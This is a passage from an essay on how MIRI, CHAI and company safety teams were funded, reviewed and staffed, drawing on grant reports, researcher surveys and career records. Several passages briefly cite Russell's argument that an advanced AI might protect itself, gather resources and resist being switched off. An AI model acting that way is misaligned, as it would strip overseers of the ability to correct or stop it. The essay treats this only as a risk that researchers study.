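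These two experts disagreed about basic facts. One listed earlier papers on delayed feedback, including some that MIRI had missed, and said two of them already covered unbounded delays, while the other knew of no earlier paper that did. One estimated that a postdoctoral researcher would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and a month or two to write them up correctly; the other estimated a day or two. Conference reviewers would probably have varied as much.

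Even so, the exercise shows that MIRI could miss errors by publishing without outside review. Soares had written beforehand that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote the paper, issued errata for it.

### MIRI's defence

Soares agreed that neither preprint was very interesting alone. "Inductive Coherence" offers a way to respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. The paper on delays offers a way to learn from patterns, such as the frequency of each digit in π. The simple methods for these two tasks did not fit together, and MIRI's attempt to combine them led to logical induction. Outsiders who received only one preprint each could not see this connection.

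He also thought the complaint about running time missed the purpose of the work. MIRI was starting from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that predicts data by weighing every program that could have produced them. No computer can carry it out, even with unlimited time. Compared with that, an algorithm that finishes after an impractically long time is an advance.

MIRI chose questions that did not suit the established methods of computer science, because it hoped that some were easy and merely neglected. Soares gave this as part of the reason for having a nonprofit do the work, since such problems are often "an awkward fit for academia". He expected the reviews of "Inductive Coherence" to resemble earlier ones from IJCAI, a mainstream conference to which MIRI had evidently submitted work. Reviewers, he thought, would find the paper well written and correct but would not see whether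 the mathematics was hard or what problem it solved.

Yudkowsky went further in an email that MIRI shared before the reviews. He predicted that the techniques that eventually made AI safe would have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He took any difficult-looking mathematics in MIRI's work as a sign that its researchers were still confused.

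If he was right, the time a graduate student would need to reproduce a result is a poor measure of its value. Many ideas in the history of mathematics looked obvious afterwards. But a group that was making no progress could make the same argument. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI had expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. Even so, Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to asking them.

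The advisers mainly doubted that Agent Foundations would be useful, even if every proof were perfect. They agreed strongly that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Soares attributed the disagreement to two other beliefs. Compared with the advisers, he thought it would be harder to align very capable systems without a principled understanding of their reasoning, and easier to use basic research to influence which kind of AI came first.

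All four advisers had just written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with two others, publicly committing to a more practical agenda, so it was no surprise that they preferred it. In a field this small, though, almost anyone qualified to judge MIRI had an agenda of their own. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most favourable of the four.

### Why MIRI still received money

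Open Philanthropy could see a case for giving MIRI anywhere from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It settled on $500,000, about what it expected to give stronger academic researchers in the field. It credited MIRI with raising the problem of aligning AI with human values early, when few others wrote about it, and with bringing people into the field. It also allowed that its own assessment might be wrong. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. MIRI (2016) welcomed the grant as the largest it had ever received.

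Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI had limited contact with mainstream academia and very little practical experience of machine learning. It also thought that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", and that this had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment or afraid to be associated with it.

This is the closest Open Philanthropy came to saying that MIRI's habits had hurt its credibility. But it was complaining about tone and professional contact, and more NeurIPS papers would have solved only part of that problem. Reviewers might have forced MIRI to explain itself in familiar terms, but its staff could still have been undiplomatic elsewhere.

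### One reader of "Logical Induction"

A year later, in 2017, Open Philanthropy increased the grant, though its opinion of most of the research had not changed. It gave $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier rate. It had originally planned a thorough reassessment after two years.

The main reason was a very positive review of "Logical Induction" by one machine learning researcher, whom Open Philanthropy did not name. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers and by the machine learning community in general. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

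Most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research, and it would not normally have offered another laboratory so much money because of one review. But the review strengthened the case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy had also made several more grants in the field by then, so a large one to MIRI no longer looked like a special endorsement.

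Experts' judgment of the work clearly mattered more here than where it was published. The explanation for the grant is based on one respected person's opinion of the result and gives no weight to where it had appeared. Similarly, in 2016 Open Philanthropy had paid people to read preprints and an unfinished draft rather than simply count conference papers.

Conferences still mattered indirectly, because Open Philanthropy trusted this reader partly for their standing in machine learning, which people in the field earn largely through conference papers. MIRI could benefit from that without a NeurIPS paper of its own, but it needed a funder willing to look for the right reader. A student or professor who came across "Logical Induction" by chance would have had no trusted reader's opinion to help them decide whether to spend a week on it.

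### A donor's yearly comparison

Small donors could not commission eight reviews, but from 2016 many of them could read a long annual survey by the pseudonymous writer Larks. In *2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks compared the task to GiveWell's evaluations of global health charities and to a securities analyst's assessment of possible investments.

In one of these reviews, Larks called MIRI's work a long-shot bet that its view of the future was correct. Anyone who accepted the bet would find MIRI "basically irreplaceable", because hardly anyone else would do the same research. Conference reviewers, by contrast, are most comfortable with papers in busy areas of research, which a donor may reasonably suspect somebody else would soon have written.

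Larks compared what each organisation had produced with its resources, and admitted that the comparison was subjective. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small organisation with a fraction of the others' money, stood out for its productivity. Larks needed to see an organisation's output to judge it this way, so MIRI's move to unpublished research in 2018 was a problem. Larks, one of MIRI's better-informed supporters, had donated to it for many years but stopped that year, citing its lack of disclosure. Soares had predicted that donors would find it harder to judge MIRI, as Larks did.

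In the reviews, Larks treated CHAI as more applied and closer to machine learning than MIRI. The reviews also covered papers from DeepMind and OpenAI, but a private donation would have made little difference to either company, so the recommendations are weak evidence of whose research Larks admired most. They are also the opinions of one person who already took the risk from advanced AI seriously, which may not have been true of most people at NeurIPS.

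### What conference authors thought of Russell's argument

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked the researchers CHAI hoped to reach about a version of CHAI's central worry. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2015. One question quoted Russell's argument that advanced AI is dangerous because it could make very good decisions in pursuit of the wrong goal. Russell included the old worry that such a machine would protect itself and acquire resources, and added that it might push to an extreme anything its designers had left out of the goal.

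The survey then asked, "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" The five possible answers ranged from "not a real problem" to "among the most important problems in the field". AI Impacts repeated the question in 2022 and 2023.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed | NeurIPS and ICML authors | NeurIPS and ICML authors | Authors from five conferences and a journal |
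| Responses to the whole survey | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| "Very important" | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| "Among the most important" | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Total for these two answers | 39% | 58% | 54% |

Not every respondent saw every question, so fewer people answered this one than the totals suggest. In 2016, another 31 percent called the problem moderately important, and only 11 percent thought it was not real. So most conference authors accepted Russell's point before CHAI had published much. They were less willing to work on the problem, since 63 percent thought it was less valuable to work on than other problems in AI at the time.

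The share choosing one of the two strongest answers rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022. The 2022 survey took place in the summer, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the public excitement that followed cannot explain the rise. CHAI's papers, Russell's book, the companies' safety research and the rapid progress of language models may have contributed, but the surveyors did not ask people what had influenced them.

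The share was slightly lower in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, but that survey covered more conferences and so a somewhat different population. The drop therefore doesn't show a loss of interest. The sharp rise in safety papers at the main conferences is a clearer sign of how the field changed after 2022.

In each of the three years, about four in five of the people invited did not reply. If researchers who worried about AI were more likely to answer, the percentages are too high. Russell wrote the argument that respondents judged for the website Edge in 2014, not for a CHAI conference paper. The survey therefore shows that many machine learning researchers could find an informal statement of the problem convincing when they were shown it.

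### Interviews and reading lists

In early 2022, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 people who worked on AI, including 86 chosen from those who had papers at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Gates described the alignment problem and the idea that a machine might resist being switched off, then discussed people's objections. About three quarters of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only about two fifths had heard of AI alignment. Even after five years of papers at these conferences, many people who published there evidently still didn't know the term "AI alignment".

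The people who agreed to a long interview about the future of AI may have been more curious about it than their colleagues. People are also often polite, which can make them more likely to agree with an argument when an interviewer explains it in person.

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, came closer to testing how researchers respond to different kinds of writing. They asked 28 machine learning researchers to read and comment on several introductions to AI safety. The favourites included Jacob Steinhardt's blog series "More Is Different for AI" and an essay by Samuel Bowman urging researchers in natural language processing to take safety seriously. The readers generally preferred pieces that machine learning researchers had written for their colleagues to long philosophical arguments.

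Neither favourite was a conference paper. A familiar author and a familiar way of arguing seem to have been enough to win readers over, even on a blog. That would help explain why reviewers disliked MIRI's preprints, which used concepts from logic for purposes unfamiliar to many computer scientists. But Steinhardt and Bowman were established academics with many conference papers, so readers may have been responding to reputations built partly on those papers. Gates and Burns could not separate these explanations with only 28 readers and a short list of texts.

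Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts in *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the self-protection and resource-gathering in Russell's argument, though others may know the idea without knowing the term.

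The least concerned people in Field's survey were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Reading about safety may have made the others more worried, which is what CHAI was counting on when it sent its papers to mainstream conferences. It is just as likely that they were already worried and read about safety for that reason.

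## Where students and staff came from and where they went

Papers also help a university group to recruit. A doctoral thesis in machine learning usually consists of several conference papers with an introduction, so a student who publishes is making progress towards the degree. Universities consider the same papers when they appoint professors, companies treat them as evidence that an applicant can finish research, and the next year's applicants read them when looking for a supervisor. Someone with little interest in AI risk could therefore have a practical reason to join CHAI. MIRI could not offer the same reason because it awards no degrees.

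Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Rohin Shah finished their doctorates at about the same time, and CHAI (2020) named the same three supervisors for both: Russell, Dragan and Abbeel. That year Russell credited Hadfield-Menell with 33 publications and 519 citations, compared with Shah's 7 and 72. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT, and Shah became a research scientist at DeepMind. Shah had less time to publish on AI because he began in programming languages and joined CHAI only in his fourth year, and DeepMind may have cared more about his newsletter than his papers. A professorship probably requires a longer list of papers than a research job at a company, though two people are little evidence for this.

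### CHAI's applicants, courses and interns

According to Russell, Berkeley's AI admissions committee had seen more and more applicants mention CHAI in their statements. He gave no figures. Several committee members were CHAI investigators, who may have been more likely to notice these mentions. Applications to study AI were also probably rising everywhere, so the number of applicants who named CHAI could have grown even if their share of all applicants had not.

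Six new PhD students came to work with Russell and Dragan in autumn 2020, a record for the centre. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) reports eight new graduate students between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. If the eight include those six, as the dates suggest, only about two joined the following year.

CHAI also recruited students who were already at Berkeley. Russell and Dragan taught a graduate course called "Human-Compatible AI" in spring 2016, a few months before the centre opened. Jaime Fisac's interest in CHAI began in that course, and Russell wrote that the centre's courses had also helped to attract Smitha Milli. Critch and Russell taught a course on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence in 2018, and Russell taught a third with two philosophers and an economist in 2020. There were also two weekly seminars, but CHAI's graduate students thought they learned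 more from one another and from the rest of Berkeley's AI laboratory, where CHAI had its offices.

According to CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019), each intern had their own research project and a PhD student who mentored them until publication. Two of these interns, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and Jordan Alexander, co-authored Shah's 2019 ICLR paper. Another, Beth Barnes, went to DeepMind, and Chris Cundy began a PhD at Stanford. The internships let CHAI see how someone worked before offering them a longer post, and gave the intern a paper to show other employers.

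CHAI's annual workshop reached people further along in their careers and grew from 30 people in 2017 to 150 in 2020. Attendance was by invitation, so the growth reflects both how many people CHAI invited and how many wanted to come.

### What became of CHAI's students

The table covers 15 people who studied at Berkeley and had links to CHAI between 2016 and 2020. The last column gives the position listed for each person on CHAI's *Our People* page in September 2026. Some entries on that page are clearly out of date, including one that lists Hadfield-Menell's start at MIT as a future event, so a few people may have moved since. An asterisk marks those who trained mainly with other groups.

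| Person | PhD years | Supervisors or field | First post | Latest post listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | Russell, Dragan and Abbeel | Facebook, for a planned year before MIT | Assistant professor, MIT |
| Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | Russell, Dragan and Abbeel | DeepMind | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Jaime Fisac | 2013–2019 | Control and robotics, partly with Dragan | Waymo (self-driving cars) | Assistant professor, Princeton |
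| Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | Computer science | Postdoctoral researcher | Research scientist, Meta |
| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | AI | FAR AI (safety nonprofit) | Founder, FAR AI |
| Daniel Filan | Not given | Russell | None listed before MATS | Research manager, MATS |
| Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | AI and computational geometry | Google DeepMind | Researcher, Google DeepMind |
| Lawrence Chan | Not clear | Dragan and Russell | Redwood Research (safety nonprofit) | Technical staff, METR (tests AI models) |
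| Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | Russell | OpenAI | Model safety team, OpenAI |
| Olivia Watkins | 2019–2024 | Abbeel and Trevor Darrell | OpenAI | Technical staff, OpenAI |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2016–2020 | Abbeel and Russell | Cruise (self-driving cars) | Research scientist, Cruise |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015–2021 | Machine ethics | Postdoctoral researcher, Cornell Tech | Chief executive, Hortus AI |
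| Dorsa Sadigh* | 2012–2017 | Shankar Sastry's laboratory | Stanford | Assistant professor, Stanford |
| Vael Gates* | 2016–2021 | Griffiths; cognitive science | Postdoctoral researcher, Stanford | Head of community, FAR AI |
| Dan Hendrycks* | 2018–2022 | Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt | Center for AI Safety (nonprofit) | Director, Center for AI Safety |

Of the 12 people without an asterisk, only Hadfield-Menell and Fisac are listed with university posts. Four work at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, three at other companies and three at nonprofits concerned with AI safety. CHAI's training therefore led to safety work more often than to professorships. The list may make the centre's record look better than it was, though, because people who left without finishing a degree are less likely to appear on an alumni page.

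The number of former CHAI students also depends on whom CHAI counts. Russell listed Sadigh first among the former students who had "received significant training from CHAI or CHAI PIs" (principal investigators, the centre's senior members). She came to CHAI from Sastry's group through a collaboration with Dragan, and finished her doctorate the year after the centre opened. By Russell's count, 33 of her 44 papers since July 2016 bore directly on CHAI's goals. That is good evidence that she shared CHAI's interests, but not that CHAI trained her. Fisac's case is less clear because his degree was in control and robotics, but he co-wrote several of the assistance-game papers.

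The 2022 report has a similar problem. It counts six CHAI students as having completed PhDs and lists their destinations, including Oregon State University. Karthika Mohan was the one who went there, but she had been a postdoctoral researcher (CHAI 2021), with a doctorate from UCLA under Judea Pearl. The correct number of new PhDs seems to be five.

Hadfield-Menell's appointment at MIT is the best evidence that alignment research could lead to an academic career. As far as CHAI knew, no major university had previously hired a professor whose job talk was mainly about the risk of misaligned machines. MIT could judge him by his papers, but it also already knew him from his master's degree there.

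Professors can then train students of their own. Stephen Casper worked with CHAI before starting a PhD at MIT under Hadfield-Menell, according to ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* (2024). Erdem Bıyık earned his PhD with Sadigh at Stanford, was a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley with Russell and Dragan, and then became a professor at the University of Southern California. MIRI could influence university students but could not supervise their degrees or appoint them to faculty posts.

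By early 2024 Dragan was leading AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, though CHAI's page lists only her Berkeley professorship. She had co-written all of the centre's robotics conference papers and so had done the most to reach robotics researchers, but CHAI now had much less of her time. DeepMind gained a safety leader who had spent years publishing for mainstream researchers.

### MIRI's workshops and engineers

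In December 2017 MIRI (2017) set a goal of hiring about ten research staff within two years, most of them software engineers who would run experiments for its new research programme. MIRI expected these engineers to be easier to find than mathematicians who could work independently. It looked mainly for programming ability and agreement with its aims. An undated advertisement, MIRI's *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings*, did not require experience of machine learning or published papers in the field.

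The people MIRI hired fit this description. Buck Shlegeris had worked at PayPal, and Ben Weinstein-Raun had written planning software for self-driving cars (MIRI, 2018). James Payor had spent three years at a software start-up and held a silver medal from the International Olympiad in Informatics, according to MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018), which announced his appointment. Edward Kmett was well known among Haskell programmers, and his contacts helped MIRI find others. Blake Jones, who joined in 2020, had a long career in operating systems and databases (MIRI's *July 2020 Newsletter* (2020) mentions Solaris and Oracle). Jesse Liptrap, one of the first engineers, did have a doctorate, in mathematics, but had spent four years at Google.

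MIRI found most of its recruits at workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. These lasted four and a half days, and MIRI paid all the participants' expenses. Participants discussed AI risk, learned about the work of MIRI and other safety groups, and practised reasoning techniques from the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that helped run the workshops. The workshops also let MIRI get to know possible employees.

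MIRI reported that eight workshops in 2018 led to one full-time hire and four internships. It thought around ten other participants had good prospects of joining within a year. MIRI hired only five researchers from all sources in 2019, so at most about half of those ten could have joined that year. Several participants joined other safety organisations, which MIRI also counted as a success.

Mathematicians had a separate route, a free summer programme of about two and a half weeks. It received 50 applications for 20 places in 2017 and more than 170 for 30 places in 2018, so the acceptance rate fell from 40 percent to less than 18 percent. As part of their training, the participants spent 10 July 2018 writing for the Alignment Forum, and *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* collects the 28 resulting posts.

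Evan Hubinger was a research intern at MIRI in 2018 and then co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization", which appeared on the Alignment Forum before MIRI hired him in 2019. Colleagues could judge his work from having worked with him and from reading what he wrote, so they hardly needed a conference to review it. On its undated careers page, *Get Involved With Our Research*, MIRI still encourages people with strong technical backgrounds to join the discussion on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong.

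In 2018 MIRI spent about $170,000 of unexpectedly large donations on internships, which let it offer engineers more competitive pay. It also gave two people grants totalling $54,000 to retrain for alignment work, and one of them became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $2,652,500 over two years, which MIRI planned to spend partly on the summer programme, workshops and internships.

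MIRI narrowly missed its goal. It had added three researchers by the end of 2018. A year later MIRI (2019) reported eight, one of whom was on a six-month trial, and a ninth, Seraphina Nix, was due to start in February 2020 after finishing her first degree. Although MIRI had expected its 2018 nondisclosure policy to make recruitment harder, it hired more people in the year after the policy than in the year before. But it was also spending much more on the search by then, so the policy may still have put off good candidates, especially academics who needed to publish.

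By the end of 2020 MIRI had largely given up on the programme it had hired most of the engineers to work on. Some of its staff kept working on alignment elsewhere. Shlegeris helped found Redwood Research, where CHAI's Lawrence Chan later worked, and Hubinger moved to the AI company Anthropic.

### The company teams

DeepMind and OpenAI published nothing like MIRI's hiring targets, so the best evidence is who joined. Most early members of their safety teams came from research, though not all from machine learning. Dario Amodei had trained as a physicist before working on AI at Baidu and Google. Paul Christiano earned his doctorate in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, and Jan Leike earned his at the Australian National University on the theory of reinforcement learning. Victoria Krakovna had studied statistics at Harvard and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Amanda Askell, who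 worked at OpenAI on the need for social scientists in AI safety, was a philosopher.

A doctorate was common but not essential. Chris Olah, who was at OpenAI by 2019, had no university degree, but he had made his name by explaining neural networks clearly in online articles and helping to found *Distill*. The companies could also employ engineers to run large experiments, and a strong programmer could get such a job without having published papers.

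Two of these early members had shown an interest in AI risk before a company hired them. Krakovna's institute funded research on it, and Christiano had written about alignment on his blog and worked with MIRI. The teams' preprints probably helped later candidates decide whether they would like the work, and OpenAI ended its 2017 post on human feedback with an invitation to apply. But the salary, the computers and the chance to work beside the people building the most advanced systems would have attracted many applicants even if the teams had published nothing.

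DeepMind and OpenAI both hired people trained at CHAI. Barnes went to DeepMind after a CHAI internship, Shah went after his doctorate, and Dennis followed later. Toyer and Watkins went to OpenAI. CHAI's conference papers may have helped all five get hired, because company researchers attended the same conferences and could easily judge the work.

### Movement between the groups

AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in AI safety, links Christiano to ten organisations, including MIRI, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and the University of California, Berkeley. He is an extreme case, but many others had links to two groups. Abbeel worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017 while he was a professor at Berkeley. Ramana Kumar, who had co-written MIRI's paper on self-updating programs, was a MIRI research associate while based at DeepMind. Jeremy Schlatter contributed to OpenAI's program for playing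 the video game Dota 2 before MIRI hired him, and Hubinger had been an intern at OpenAI. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021 to work on alignment.

CHAI and MIRI were a short distance apart in Berkeley, and their researchers and interns spent time together. Researchers from both groups spent a day in April 2018 working on problems that interested them. CHAI (2018) reported that five of its interns, seven of MIRI's and one unaffiliated participant met for a weekend that August to discuss the foundations of AI safety and its open problems. The CHAI interns included Chan and Alexander Turner, and the MIRI interns included Hubinger and Alex Appel, who later developed infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy. Chan became a PhD student at CHAI. Turner, who wrote the NeurIPS paper on power-seeking, returned to CHAI as a research fellow in 2022 and now works at Google DeepMind.

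Daniel Filan had more contact with both groups than most. According to CHAI (2018), he attended MIRI's summer programme that year, discussed alignment with its researchers and participants, and gave a short talk about CHAI. He also told people about jobs at CHAI during EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) listed one of his posts among work by MIRI's staff and interns.

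CHAI's students and staff also served as "ambassadors" for participants in MIRI's workshops for computer scientists, and did the same at effective altruism conferences. Someone might hear about AI risk at a MIRI workshop, get advice from a CHAI student and end up at DeepMind. None of the three organizations would deserve all the credit, and a survey that recorded only the person's final employer would miss what MIRI and CHAI contributed.

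### Other explanations for who joined

CHAI's publication record can hardly have brought eight of its students to Berkeley. Six of the 12 people without an asterisk had begun their doctorates by autumn 2016, before the first assistance-game paper appeared at NeurIPS that December. The other two, Milli and Gleave, started in 2017 and must have applied at around the time of that conference.

CHAI's strategy of publishing at conferences may still have kept some students in alignment. Hadfield-Menell, for example, turned towards AI safety after he had started at Berkeley. Once conferences were accepting papers on the subject, a student already in the department could take it up with less risk to their career. In its first years, CHAI's strategy more plausibly had this effect than brought in applicants from elsewhere, but nothing in the career records confirms it.

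Berkeley's standing explains much of CHAI's appeal to students. It has one of the best-known AI departments in the world, and a student who came for CHAI and later lost interest could move to another supervisor without leaving the university. The effect of Berkeley's reputation is hard to separate from that of Russell's. His textbook, public talks and 2016 course all reached students before CHAI had published any papers, and *Human Compatible* came out a year before the record intake of 2020. The book could have attracted as many of those students as CHAI's NeurIPS papers did.

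A PhD student earns far less than a software engineer, so pay cannot explain why anyone chose CHAI, but it probably helps explain why so many of its graduates went to companies. In 2017 MIRI offered excellent researchers whatever salary they needed, but it advertised for engineers who would accept less than the market rate. It could compete for programmers who cared about its mission, but would have struggled to attract those who mainly wanted money.

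Interest in AI risk is the hardest explanation to rule out. Shah joined CHAI because he had become convinced that safe AI was important. By 2016 Filan had already worked with Marcus Hutter and others on whether a machine would rewrite its own goals. Steven Wang, an intern and then an engineer at CHAI, became interested through the career guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good through their work. CHAI also looked for recruits at effective altruism conferences, where many people already knew the argument about AI risk.

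Applications to MIRI's summer programme more than tripled between 2017 and 2018, although MIRI presented very little at major AI conferences. Interest in alignment was evidently growing even without conference papers to attract it, so CHAI would probably have received more applications in those years wherever it published. The comparison is rough because the two groups may have attracted different people. A programme for mathematicians who liked forum posts would not necessarily have appealed to a roboticist choosing between Berkeley and Stanford.

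### How to separate the explanations

The simplest improvement would be for CHAI, MIRI and the companies to ask every applicant, including those they rejected, where they first read about alignment, which papers or posts they knew and what other offers they had. Answers given then would be more reliable than memories from years later. People with offers from both CHAI and another strong AI department would be especially informative, because Berkeley's reputation alone would not explain their choice.

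A stricter test could use papers that a conference narrowly accepted or rejected. Two alignment papers with nearly the same review scores are probably of similar quality, but one may be accepted and the other left as a preprint. If the accepted paper's authors then receive more enquiries from students, the venue is part of the reason. Comparing papers from the same group would also hold the supervisor, university, subject and pay roughly constant. ICLR makes the reviews of rejected papers public, so researchers could find suitable pairs. There were too few alignment papers to do this in 2019, but there are hundreds a year now.

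MIRI's policy change in November 2018 allows another comparison, because its public output shrank while its location, leaders and subject stayed much the same. The comparison would ideally use applications from before and after the change, counted separately for mathematicians, academics and engineers, alongside applications to a similar programme that kept publishing. Hiring numbers are a poor substitute because MIRI could have maintained them by running more workshops.

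Berkeley could use old application files to answer part of the question for CHAI. It could count how many applicants each year named CHAI, a particular paper, Russell's book or AI risk in general, and divide each count by the number who applied to study AI. If mentions of the papers rose soon after each conference while mentions of Russell and of AI risk stayed level, the case that the venue drew applicants would be much stronger than it is now.
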